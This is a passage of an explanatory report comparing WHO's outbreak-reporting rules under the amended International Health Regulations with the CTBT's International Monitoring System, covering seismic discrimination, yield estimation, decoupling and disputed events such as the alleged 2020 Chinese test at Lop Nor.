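After COVID-19, states proposed more than 300 changes to the regulations. They adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024, and most states have been bound by it since 19 September 2025. The main innovation is a level of alarm above the existing one, the "pandemic emergency". WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out its conditions. A communicable disease must already qualify as an international emergency, and it must also:

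- be spreading widely in several states
- exceed what their health systems can handle
- cause substantial social or economic disruption
- require rapid international action across governments and societies.

A high risk of meeting the first three conditions is enough, so the Director-General does not have to wait until hospitals are full. The new level also depends on how much harm a disease does, whereas WHO's pandemic phases in 2009 were based only on its spread.

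The amendments did less to change who controls the evidence. Under the old text, WHO "may" share its information with other states if a state refuses its help and the danger is great enough. The amendments changed "may" to "should". A similar change encourages states to consult WHO when they don't yet know enough about an event to classify it. Each state must also name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. But WHO still needs permission to investigate on site. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, concludes that the amendments give WHO no new powers.

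In *Expert independent panel calls for urgent reform of pandemic prevention*, the Panel proposed that WHO should be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without approval, and send experts at the shortest possible notice. Sophie Harman, a professor of international politics, doubted in 2021 that this would happen and asked which states would let WHO in without their permission. The amendments did not give WHO these powers.

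The United States isn't bound by even these modest changes, because it formally rejected them on 18 July 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). It had given notice that January that it would leave WHO. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemic preparedness with 153 votes in favour, and the United States, Israel and Argentina voted against, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026).

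The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that WHO's members adopted in May 2025, could do more to change the incentives. Under its unfinished annex, countries would rapidly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return get fair access to the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests. The meningitis programme used the same principle when it gave vaccine to countries that reported epidemics. Countries can't sign the agreement until they adopt the annex.

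In October 2026, negotiators were still divided over which pathogens to cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and how to govern the system (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target for finishing the annex is WHO's annual assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

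### What independent detection adds

Open-source detection raises q, the chance that others will find out about an outbreak anyway, which gives a government a reason to report early and be believed. In December 2019, news of the Wuhan notices reached WHO within a day, and the Chinese authorities could not have kept the outbreak secret for long after that. The effect is weaker where officials control the press or few people have internet access, because the software can find only what somebody has written. The seismic sensors used to detect nuclear tests don't have this limitation.

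Knowing that an outbreak exists is also much less useful than knowing what it is. Identifying a new disease takes specimens, and judging how it spreads takes patient records and contact with the doctors. The affected state controls all of these until someone carries the disease abroad. WHO's partners could examine SARS patients in Hanoi and Hong Kong, and Thailand could confirm a COVID-19 case itself, but only after each disease had crossed a border. The models that Laxminarayan and colleagues cite suggest that health agencies could contain an emerging flu pandemic if they learned within three weeks of the first case that the virus was spreading between people. COVID-19 is a different disease, but WHO's first team reached Wuhan nearly four weeks after doctors there had sent off their sample.

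Unofficial reports can also hurt countries that have done nothing wrong. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* warns that false rumours can lead to social disruption and unjustified sanctions, especially in poor countries that can't quickly disprove them. This risk is a good reason for WHO to check with the state before acting, but a weaker reason to keep waiting when the state doesn't answer.

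A right of inspection would help, but few states are likely to grant it, and inspectors who arrived against a government's wishes would still need its hospitals to cooperate. If a state has not answered basic questions about a new respiratory disease within the 24 hours allowed, WHO could instead advise other governments to assume that the disease spreads between people. This would cause some false alarms and would be hard on states that are short of staff, so WHO should also offer help immediately. But a state with reassuring evidence would have a strong reason to share it, and WHO could give the advice without anyone's permission.

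## How the nuclear test monitoring network detects an explosion

WHO needs a state's permission to investigate an outbreak on its territory, but a nuclear test can be detected from abroad because the explosion sends waves through the Earth and may leak radioactive gas that drifts across borders. The International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of sensors, records these signs. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, established the network, and the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs it.

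The IMS detects a nuclear test only after it has happened, so it can't warn people to get clear of the blast. It can only warn of a weapons programme or a breach of the rules against testing. That warning can come years before the weapons that the programme may go on to produce. North Korea's first test, for example, came almost eleven years before its sixth and largest. The network may also deter governments that expect a test to be detected.

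The CTBT opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force. Nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States, Russia and China. The CTBTO therefore runs the network provisionally, on a budget of about $139 million in 2025, according to its *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

Before the comprehensive test ban treaty, the nuclear powers monitored each other's tests with their own instruments. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) recounts that the United States discovered the first Soviet test, in August 1949, through routine air sampling over the Pacific. By the mid-1990s, other countries no longer wanted to depend on evidence held mainly by the United States, and they insisted on a system whose data every member could see.

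### Four kinds of sensor

Seismometers, which measure ground shaking, matter most because every known nuclear test since China's last atmospheric test in 1980 has been underground. The 50 primary seismic stations send data continuously to the CTBTO's data centre in Vienna. The 120 auxiliary stations also record continuously, but send data only when the centre requests more detail about an event.

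Hydroacoustic stations pick up the sound of explosions in the sea. Sound travels so far through one layer of the deep ocean that 11 stations are enough for the whole world. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) estimates that the network can detect an underwater explosion equal to 10 tonnes of TNT anywhere, and one equal to less than a tonne in most of the oceans.

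Infrasound stations pick up sound too low for people to hear, mainly from explosions in the atmosphere. Wind and weather make these signals hard to interpret. The data centre has at times had to shut down its automatic infrasound processing because it produced too many false alarms.

Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles on air filters, and some also sample xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions produce in radioactive forms. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep up through cracks in the rock for weeks. Only radioactive material can show that an explosion was nuclear, since the other three kinds of sensor show only that something exploded. This evidence is slow and uncertain, because some gas has to escape and the wind has to carry it to a station. For a 1-kiloton underground test (equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT), the National Research Council estimates an average chance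 of 88% that a nearly complete network would detect xenon within two weeks. This estimate assumes that a tenth of the xenon escapes immediately, but a well-sealed test may release much less.

The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of stations that meet its technical standards, and its background document shows how much of their data arrived in 2024:

| Type of station | Planned | Certified at the end of 2025 | Average data availability in 2024 |
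|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84.1% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 84.5% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 97.5% |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 95.5% for particles, 87.3% for xenon |
| Total | 321 | 293 | |

The CTBTO had also certified 14 of 16 planned laboratories, bringing the total to 307 of 337 facilities. On 5 October 2026 it certified one more infrasound station, at Palmer Station in Antarctica, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026). The university says each station should be online at least 98% of the time, but none of the 2024 averages reached that level. In July 2026, a repair gave the hydroacoustic network full coverage for the first time (the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*).

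### From signals to a located event

A good seismic station may record hundreds of signals a day, most of them from earthquakes and mines. The CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes how the data centre turns these signals into a list of events. Software first searches each station's data separately for disturbances and notes when each one arrived, how strong it was and which direction it came from.

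The next step, association, is to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. This is difficult because one earthquake produces several kinds of wave, and waves from different earthquakes overlap. At the prototype data centre, which ran from 1995 to 2000, at least 40% of each day's detections matched no event. Most of these came from disturbances too small for three stations to record.

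To locate an event, the software guesses its place, depth and time, calculates when the waves should have reached each station, and adjusts the guess until the calculated times fit the recorded ones as closely as possible. The gap between the arrivals of two types of wave helps by indicating how far away the event was. P-waves, which push and pull the rock along their direction of travel, arrive first. S-waves, which shake the rock from side to side, travel at about 60% of the speed of P-waves. If P-waves travel at 8 kilometres per second, those from an event 1,200 kilometres away arrive after 150 seconds and the S-waves after 250, so a gap of 100 seconds implies a distance of about 1,200 kilometres.

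Locating an explosion reliably usually requires three stations and a good model of the rock the waves pass through, because waves travel faster through some rocks than others. Monitors aim to narrow the location to an area of 1,000 square kilometres, the largest that the treaty would let inspectors search.

The software produces event lists within one, four and six hours. Analysts then check every event, delete those that aren't real, separate events that the software has merged and look for any it has missed. Their review cuts the list by about half. In 2012, according to the National Research Council, the reviewed list took about ten days because the analysts worked only during business hours. Once the treaty is in force, it should take about two days.

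### Telling explosions from earthquakes

About 7,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur each year, and about 60,000 of magnitude 3 or more, but states have declared only six nuclear tests this century. This is an extreme case of the base-rate problem. A rule that mistook only 1% of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more for explosions would wrongly flag about 70 a year, so analysts need several signs that agree.

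The most useful signs for telling an explosion from an earthquake come from how each produces seismic waves. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in all directions, which produces strong P-waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong S-waves and surface waves. P-waves and S-waves are body waves, which pass through the Earth's interior, while surface waves travel along the ground.

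Analysts therefore compare an event's body-wave magnitude (mb) with its surface-wave magnitude (Ms). When an explosion and a shallow earthquake have equally strong body waves, the earthquake's surface waves are typically six to eight times larger, according to the National Academy of Sciences. Each whole unit of magnitude means waves ten times larger, so the earthquake's Ms is typically about 0.8 to 0.9 units higher.

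Below about magnitude 4, surface waves are usually too weak to measure from far away, so analysts compare P-waves with S-waves at stations within about 1,600 kilometres. A South Korean station recorded both North Korea's 2006 test and a 2002 earthquake in the same region. The test produced large P-waves and much smaller S-waves, while the earthquake produced small P-waves and much larger S-waves.

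An event's depth and location can often rule out an explosion. Nobody can drill deep enough to set off a bomb far below 10 kilometres, so an event that deep is almost certainly natural. About 70% of earthquakes occur under the ocean, where an explosion in the water would make a very loud sound. If the hydroacoustic stations record no such sound, the event was probably an earthquake.

The CTBTO uses rules of this kind to "screen out" natural events automatically. One rule nearly screened out North Korea's tests in 2006 and 2009, because their surface waves were unusually strong for explosions, and the CTBTO replaced it in 2010. If the rule had removed the tests, the network would have detected them but failed to identify them as possible explosions, as when Chinese laboratories found influenza in Guangdong and missed SARS. The mistake would have done less harm than the one in Guangdong, because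 governments would still have had the recordings and North Korea's own announcements.

Chemical explosions are harder to rule out. Mining companies usually set off many small charges in sequence, which leaves a recognisable pattern. But a single chemical charge buried deep enough to contain the blast produces the same seismic signal as a small nuclear one. In September 2026 the US nuclear weapons agency made use of this similarity, setting off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

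### Arrays and past recordings

An array, a group of 5 to 30 seismometers spread over several square kilometres, can detect weaker signals than a single instrument. A wave from a distant event reaches the instruments in a predictable order. Software shifts the recordings so that the wave lines up, then adds them together. The signal grows with each recording, while random noise partly cancels out. If the noise at each instrument were independent, 25 instruments would improve the ratio of signal to noise fivefold (the square root of 25), so the array could detect waves one-fifth as large, a gain of 0.7 magnitude units. The delays between instruments also show which direction the wave came from.

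Recordings of past events can help the network detect new ones. Waves from two events in nearly the same place take nearly the same path to a station, so their recordings have similar shapes even if one event was much larger. Software can slide an old recording along new data and look for a match, a method called cross-correlation. A match can reveal a signal that would otherwise look like noise. The method needs a recording of an earlier event nearby, so it works better at an old test site than at a new one.

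The value of nearby recordings became clear after the Soviet Union broke up. Western seismologists had used distant stations to identify most of the underground tests at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. When archives of recordings from Central Asia became available, researchers found 26 more, most of them below one kiloton. Without the archives, nobody outside the Soviet Union could have known how many tests had been missed.

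Older recordings can also help show that a suspicious event was not a nuclear test. On 31 December 1992, a small event of about magnitude 2.5 occurred near Russia's test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Researchers spent several months studying how seismic waves travel from that area before they identified it as an earthquake.

### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the size of an underground nuclear explosion with the formula

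mb = A + B log Y,

where Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. A depends mainly on how well the rock of the region transmits P-waves. B describes how quickly magnitude rises with yield. Rearranged to give the yield, the formula is

Y = 10^((mb − A) / B).

The National Research Council uses A = 4.45 for Lop Nor, China's test site, and A = 4.05 for Nevada, where P-waves weaken more on their way to distant stations. For events below magnitude 4 it uses B = 1.0. An event of magnitude 3.8 then has a yield of

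- 10^(3.8 − 4.45) = 10^(−0.65) ≈ 0.22 kilotons at Lop Nor
- 10^(3.8 − 4.05) = 10^(−0.25) ≈ 0.56 kilotons in Nevada.

The same recording could therefore come from an explosion of 220 or 560 tonnes, depending on where it took place. North Korea and most of Russia transmit waves well, as Lop Nor does, while Iran and much of Turkey transmit them less well, more like Nevada.

For larger tests, B is about 0.75. Engineers bury bigger devices deeper to contain the blast, so magnitude rises more slowly with yield. The National Research Council didn't expect anyone to adjust the depth this way for very small tests, so it used 1.0. That value is also more cautious, because it gives a higher yield. With B = 0.75, the yield of the magnitude 3.8 event at Lop Nor would be estimated at only 0.14 kilotons.

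The material around the device can affect the magnitude even more than the region does. The National Academy of Sciences estimates that an explosion in clay or water may need only a tenth of the yield, or less, to produce the same magnitude as one in hard rock, while an explosion in soft rock may need ten times the yield or more. A state could also try to weaken the seismic waves by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling.

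### Why the published thresholds differ

A detection threshold is the smallest event that a system will notice with a stated confidence. In February 2026 the head of the CTBTO, Robert Floyd, said that the IMS could detect nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (CTBTO (2026)). This looks worse than the estimates from 2012:

| Threshold | Source | What it describes |
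|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 tonnes | Design aim, reported by the National Academy of Sciences | The size down to which planners wanted the IMS to support monitoring |
| About 200 tonnes | National Research Council | Detection worldwide, mainly from distant stations |
| About 20 tonnes | National Research Council | Detection by stations within about 1,600 km, in countries of concern to the United States |
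| About 500 tonnes | CTBTO | Detection of nuclear tests by the IMS |

The design aim, which was never a formal specification, dates from a time when seismologists worked mostly with distant recordings. The network turned out to be more sensitive than they had planned.

Geology could explain most of the gap between 200 and 500 tonnes. The 2012 figure of 200 tonnes corresponds to magnitude 3.8 in rock that transmits seismic waves well. In rock like Nevada's, the same magnitude corresponds to 560 tonnes, so the 500-tonne figure may also apply to less favourable places.

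The CTBTO may instead have allowed for the larger size an event must be for analysts to identify it as well as detect it. With distant recordings, the difference is generally about half a magnitude unit. With B = 1.0, that means about three times the yield, or about 630 tonnes instead of 200. The CTBTO's statement doesn't give a confidence level or a type of rock, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. Either is more likely than a loss of sensitivity, since the National Research Council's map of detection thresholds used only 38 primary stations and the CTBTO has now certified 45.

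The 20-tonne figure depends on which sensors are nearby. The US Air Force runs its own monitoring system and can focus it on particular countries, while the IMS has to cover the whole world fairly evenly. Thousands of other seismometers, most of them installed to study earthquakes, can also help detect a test. A small test near a dense network is much easier to detect than the same test in a remote area.

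The National Research Council generally defines a detection threshold as the level at which an explosion has a 90% chance of being detected by enough stations to estimate its location. So the network would miss one test in ten at the threshold, and the chance of detection falls gradually below it. But a weapons programme may need several tests. If each has a 30% chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one of five is about 83% (1 − 0.7^5). This assumes that the chances are independent, which they may not be if a state uses the same poorly covered site each time.

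The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, including those too small for the IMS to detect. On 30 October 2025 Floyd said that the system "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO (2025)). This claim is hard to reconcile with a detection threshold of 500 tonnes. In April 2026 he told reporters that the CTBTO was "way less confident" below that level, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet.

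The later statements are more accurate. The October assurance was also badly timed, because President Trump had just accused Russia and China of conducting very small underground tests, the kind the network is least able to detect. If the IMS detects nothing, that is strong evidence against a 5-kiloton test but weak evidence against a 5-tonne one. Negative results from AI capability evaluations have the same weakness when testers can't say how large an ability their elicitation might have missed.

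### North Korea's six tests

The IMS detected all six declared tests by North Korea, the only state known to have tested nuclear weapons this century. The CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* describes how the network performed as it grew.

Only about 60% of the network was operating when North Korea carried out its first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded the explosion. Two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, detected traces of radioactive xenon. More than 60 seismic stations recorded the second test, in May 2009.

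In February 2013, 94 seismic stations recorded North Korea's third nuclear test, and member states had the data before the country announced it. Stations in Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon about 55 days after the explosion. Xenon-133, one of the forms that monitors look for, loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so more than 99.9% of it had decayed by then. The network detected two more North Korean tests in 2016.

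North Korea's sixth nuclear test took place on 3 September 2017. Thirty-six seismic stations contributed to the automatic detection, and governments received the first automatic analysis about an hour later. By 5 September analysts had used data from 131 seismic stations, narrowed the location to 109 square kilometres and concluded that the event was consistent with a man-made explosion, according to the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017).

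The analysts also raised the magnitude from 5.8 to 6.1. With the values for well-transmitting rock and larger tests (A = 4.45 and B = 0.75), this increase of 0.3 units raises the estimated yield from about 63 to about 158 kilotons, a factor of about 2.5. Both estimates are rough, because nobody fitted the formula to North Korea's site and the depth of the explosion also affects the magnitude.

A second event came eight and a half minutes after the explosion. It was 2.0 magnitude units smaller, and its waves overlapped with the end of the explosion's. Cross-correlation placed it at about the same spot. The CTBTO said at the time that it was not an explosion, and by April 2018 the evidence suggested it was the collapse of the cavity the bomb had made.

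This is a good record, but North Korea had no reason to hide the six explosions. It announced its tests, and in 2006 it declared six days ahead that it intended to test. It also used a region where waves travel well. The record is therefore better evidence about open tests than about secret ones. Detection also did not stop the programme, and North Korea carried out five more tests after the UN Security Council condemned the first.

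### Who decides that an explosion was nuclear

The CTBTO collects the data, locates events and screens out those that look natural, but under the treaty the member states judge whether an event was a nuclear test and who was responsible. They can ask the CTBTO for technical advice, do their own analysis and add evidence from their own satellites, aircraft and seismometers.

The division is less sharp in practice, because the CTBTO can influence the judgement considerably without making it. After social media users claimed that two seismic events in Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests, CTBTO analysts found them entirely consistent with earthquakes. Floyd said countries "breathed a sigh of relief" when the organisation made this public.

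The 2017 test also shows that states don't have to wait for every kind of evidence. The CTBTO said at the time that the explosion could be classified as nuclear only if radioactivity was detected, and no station ever detected any. Yet the CTBTO now lists it among North Korea's nuclear tests. North Korea had announced the test, and a chemical explosion of that size would have needed well over 100,000 tonnes of explosives.

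The CTBTO leaves its member states to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, and it sends them its data without asking the state that may have carried out the test. This is a clear advantage over the arrangements for disease outbreaks, in which WHO must ask the affected state to verify a report. Encryption and intrusion detectors at the stations make the data hard to falsify. Any of the 187 states that have signed the treaty can check the recordings, and the CTBTO offers software and training to those with few experts.

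The disadvantage is that states may disagree, and some of them have evidence they must keep secret. The National Research Council judged US monitoring superior to the IMS but warned that secrecy may limit its use in diplomacy. If the United States accused another country of conducting a test too small for the IMS to detect, it might have to choose between revealing how it knew and asking other governments to trust it.

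## Can the test ban be verified? Disputed events from 1979 to 2020

North Korea announced its nuclear tests, so governments had little reason to argue about what the sensors had recorded. Fainter signals that no state has claimed have caused much longer disputes. These disputes raise the question of how large a test the other parties to a ban could safely miss.

### A flash in 1979 and a tremor in 1997

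On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light over the remote ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. The Vela satellites monitored the atmosphere and space for nuclear explosions. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because its shock wave heats the surrounding air until the air turns opaque and briefly hides the fireball. When the shock wave cools, the fireball shines through again. Vela satellites had recorded dozens of double flashes before, all from nuclear tests.

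President Carter's science adviser was Frank Press, who had chaired the international committee on La Soufrière three years earlier. The White House convened a panel of outside scientists, which concluded in 1980 that the flash had probably not come from a nuclear explosion. The satellite's two light sensors had recorded different relative brightnesses, which a distant explosion could not easily explain. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and sunlight had glinted off the debris. Scientists at the US Naval Research Laboratory disagreed because they thought sounds recorded by underwater microphones matched an explosion. Air Force planes searched for fallout and found none. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, but no state has admitted to a test, and experts still don't agree on what caused the flash.

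A similar explosion would probably leave more evidence today, because the IMS could pick up its sound and fallout, although the network has no satellites. The National Research Council cites an earlier estimate that the complete network could identify atmospheric tests above 500 to 1,000 tonnes as nuclear. If the 1979 flash was a test, its yield was probably a few thousand tonnes.

On 16 August 1997 seismometers recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Russia's test site on Novaya Zemlya. American officials knew of recent activity at the site, and their early analysis suggested an explosion. Russia said it was an earthquake. More careful calculations placed the event under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the test site. Seismologists also found that a smaller shock, which looked like an aftershock, had occurred in the same area a few hours after the first. In November the CIA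 announced that the event had not been nuclear, though the agency would not say for certain that it was an earthquake. Most seismologists have since concluded that it was.

This false alarm lasted less than three months, because seismologists in several countries could check the location against their own recordings. Nobody could check the 1979 flash this way, because only one satellite had detected it.

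### The 1999 Senate debate

The US Senate rejected the CTBT on 13 October 1999, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority. Many opponents thought the United States might one day have to test its own ageing weapons. They also argued that nobody could verify the treaty, because it bans explosions of any size and the smallest ones escape detection. Ten days before the vote, the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA could not monitor low-yield Russian tests precisely enough to be sure Russia was complying.

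Supporters replied that tests too small to detect would have little military value. This argument reflects a standard that Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, gave senators in 1988 during the debate on a missile treaty. He considered verification effective if the United States would detect any *militarily significant* violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. Supporters added that the test ban would bring a worldwide sensor network and a right to inspect suspicious sites.

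Spring and Dodge (2013) restate the opponents' case in *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. They point out that supporters wrongly predicted that the network would not be built without ratification. They consider the network useful but not sufficient, because it can't detect the smallest tests and may not be able to prove that an explosion was nuclear. They also cite the strategist Fred Iklé's 1961 argument that a violator's gain depends on how other states respond once they detect the violation.

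Iklé's point is right, but North Korea has shown that it applies to large tests as much as to small ones. People disagree about small tests mostly because they disagree about the purpose of verification. No existing sensor network can show that every state is keeping a promise not to carry out any nuclear explosions. If the aim is instead to stop anyone from gaining an important advantage, the network only has to detect tests large enough to provide one.

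### Which tests are militarily significant

The National Research Council tried to work out in 2012 what a state could gain from secret tests of different sizes. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, summarises some of the same findings. Together they suggest the following:

| Yield | Could outsiders detect it? | What the tester might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 tonne | Essentially not, without access to the site | Some data on weapon safety and materials, mainly for states with long testing experience |
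| 1 to 100 tonnes | Only where monitoring is good, and less easily if the tester muffles the blast | Safety tests and simple low-yield weapons |
| 100 tonnes to 1 kiloton | Usually, unless the tester muffles the blast | Better versions of some designs, and checks on some untested ones |
| Several kilotons | Probably, even if the tester tries to hide it | Confidence in new types of strategic weapon |

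This supports the treaty's defenders on the weapons that worried the Senate most. The council concluded that Russia and China would need several multi-kiloton tests before they could confidently deploy strategic weapons outside the range of their past designs. A country with no testing experience could build a simple fission weapon without any test, so even a perfect sensor network would not prevent that.

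According to the council, a state that wanted a 90% chance of *escaping* notice would have to keep its yield to about a third of the usual detection threshold. Its chance of hiding three such tests would fall to 73%, though it may need only one to check a particular problem.

The weak point in the defenders' case is that a test's significance depends on who carries it out and who feels threatened. The United States has carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests and China only 45, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, so Chinese scientists would probably learn more from each new test. The council mainly asked whether a secret test would force the United States to resume testing, and found no case in which it would. A neighbour of Russia might worry more about new short-range, low-yield weapons. But the council thought Russia could almost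 certainly build those from past designs without testing, so even a perfectly verified ban would not remove that threat.

The standard could also help AI developers decide how sensitive their capability evaluations need to be. A test that misses small improvements is good enough if none of them could enable severe harm. Weapons scientists can use decades of nuclear tests to judge the value of a given yield, but AI developers have much less evidence about how much additional ability would make an attack possible.

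### How decoupling weakens the signal

In an ordinary underground test, the device is in close contact with the rock, and the explosion crushes and pushes the rock. In a decoupled test, the device explodes inside a large underground chamber. Much of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas in the chamber, so the rock moves less and sends out weaker seismic waves. The NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, compares this to a stealth aircraft, which looks smaller on radar than it is.

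Seismologists describe the effect with a decoupling factor, which is the real yield divided by the yield inferred from the seismic waves. In the formula for small explosions, a factor of 10 lowers the magnitude by 1.0 and a factor of 70 lowers it by about 1.85.

The evidence for these factors is thin. According to the National Research Council, the highest factor on record is 70, from an American test in salt in 1966. The 380-tonne explosion looked like one of about 5.4 tonnes. A larger Soviet test in 1976, also in salt, achieved a factor of only 10 to 20. Nobody is known to have tried a decoupled nuclear test in hard rock, for which the council assumes a factor of 20 to 40. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform* (Kitov, 2026) cites chemical explosions in tunnel-like cavities that achieved factors of only about 5 to 10.

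The uncertainty is a problem for testers as well as monitors. If a state expects decoupling to muffle its test by a factor of 40 but achieves only 10, the test will look four times as large as planned. Theoretical calculations have overestimated the factor by 1.8 to 4 times. Decoupling is also less effective against the high-frequency waves that nearby stations can detect, and radioactive gas may still escape through cracks in the rock.

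For these reasons, the council judged decoupling credible only for tests below a few kilotons worldwide, and below a few hundred tonnes at well-monitored sites. Some tests in this range could help an experienced nuclear state improve its weapons, so decoupling is the most serious technical objection to the claim that undetected tests hardly matter.

### The allegation about 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to hide its testing and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns" about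 activity at Lop Nor and elsewhere.

The CTBTO responded the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this finding. On 11 February China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, argued that the CTBTO's finding "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). Li also accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. In October 2025 President Trump had ordered new nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that order just before making the allegation.

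On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nor, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything other than an explosion. He would not tell NPR whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic readings.

On the same day Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, issued another statement, now saying that the network had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 a.m. universal time, the time the United States had given. They were far below the 500-tonne level at which the IMS can identify events consistent with a nuclear test. The CTBTO (2026) concluded that, "with this data alone", nobody could determine their cause with confidence.

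The CTBTO's statements are compatible but give very different impressions. The earlier one was about possible tests of hundreds of tonnes, and the network had recorded nothing that looked that large. But a decoupled test of that size could look like a test of only 20 tonnes. China therefore treated the lack of a clear signal as proof that nothing had happened, when the network could easily have failed to identify the kind of test the United States had described.

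### What independent analysts found

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found a small signal from the Lop Nor region at the same time. Its P-waves were strong compared with its S-waves, as expected from an explosion. But earthquakes can also show this pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

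The locations are some evidence against a test, but not strong evidence. In *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, Rusten (2026) notes that the CTBTO placed both events more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the former test site. However, NORSAR cautioned that it could not determine the location precisely from its data.

The pair of signals does not settle the matter either. An article by Richard Stone in *Science*, excerpted in Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?*, explains that two closely spaced jolts can come from an explosion and the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. A collapse should occur in the same place as the explosion, as it did after North Korea's 2017 test. The CTBTO's coordinates put the 2020 events about 59 kilometres apart. Unless those locations are badly wrong, the second event was not a collapse caused by the first.

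CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in satellite images and no seismic event at Lop Nor in the public databases it searched. The lack of a listed event is weak evidence against a test, because standard lists leave out many small events. Kitov estimates that the CTBTO's reviewed list is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0 in this part of China. An event of magnitude 2.75 makes waves about 18 times smaller than one of magnitude 4.0.

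Kitov looked for events that the CTBTO's reviewed list had missed. He searched IMS recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 for signals that resembled those of 76 earlier events in the region. Automatic processing found 30 small events where the list had only one. The listed event was too strong for anyone to mistake for a hidden test, and it happened 80 minutes after the signals in question.

Twenty of the 30 events occurred between 6:00 and 15:00, compared with about 11 if they had been spread evenly over the day. Kitov concludes that mining and other industrial activity probably caused most of them. This shows that small events are common in the region, so an event is not suspicious just because it is missing from the official list.

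But his study doesn't show what happened at 9:18. He knew only the date of the alleged test and did not discuss the two signals. No analyst had reviewed his 30 events. His templates came from a CTBTO list that began after China's last acknowledged test, in 1996, so none of them was a recording of a known Chinese test. A search using recordings of China's old tests as templates would be more informative. Liang cites a 2020 report suggesting that such recordings could reveal explosions of a few tonnes or less at known test sites.

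### One magnitude, several explanations

With the formula for small explosions in rock that transmits seismic waves well, a magnitude of 2.75 gives

Y = 10^(2.75 − 4.45) = 10^(−1.70) ≈ 0.020 kilotons,

or about 20 tonnes. If the explosion was decoupled, its true yield was 20 tonnes multiplied by the decoupling factor. The same reading therefore fits several explanations:

| Explanation | Decoupling factor | Nuclear yield |
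|---|---|---|
| Earthquake, mine blast or other chemical explosion | Does not apply | None |
| Nuclear test in close contact with rock | 1 | About 20 tonnes |
| Nuclear test, muffled as much as chemical explosions in tunnel-like cavities | 5 to 10 | 100 to 200 tonnes |
| Nuclear test, muffled as much as the National Research Council assumes for hard rock | 20 to 40 | 400 to 800 tonnes |
| Nuclear test, muffled as much as the best case on record | 70 | About 1.4 kilotons |

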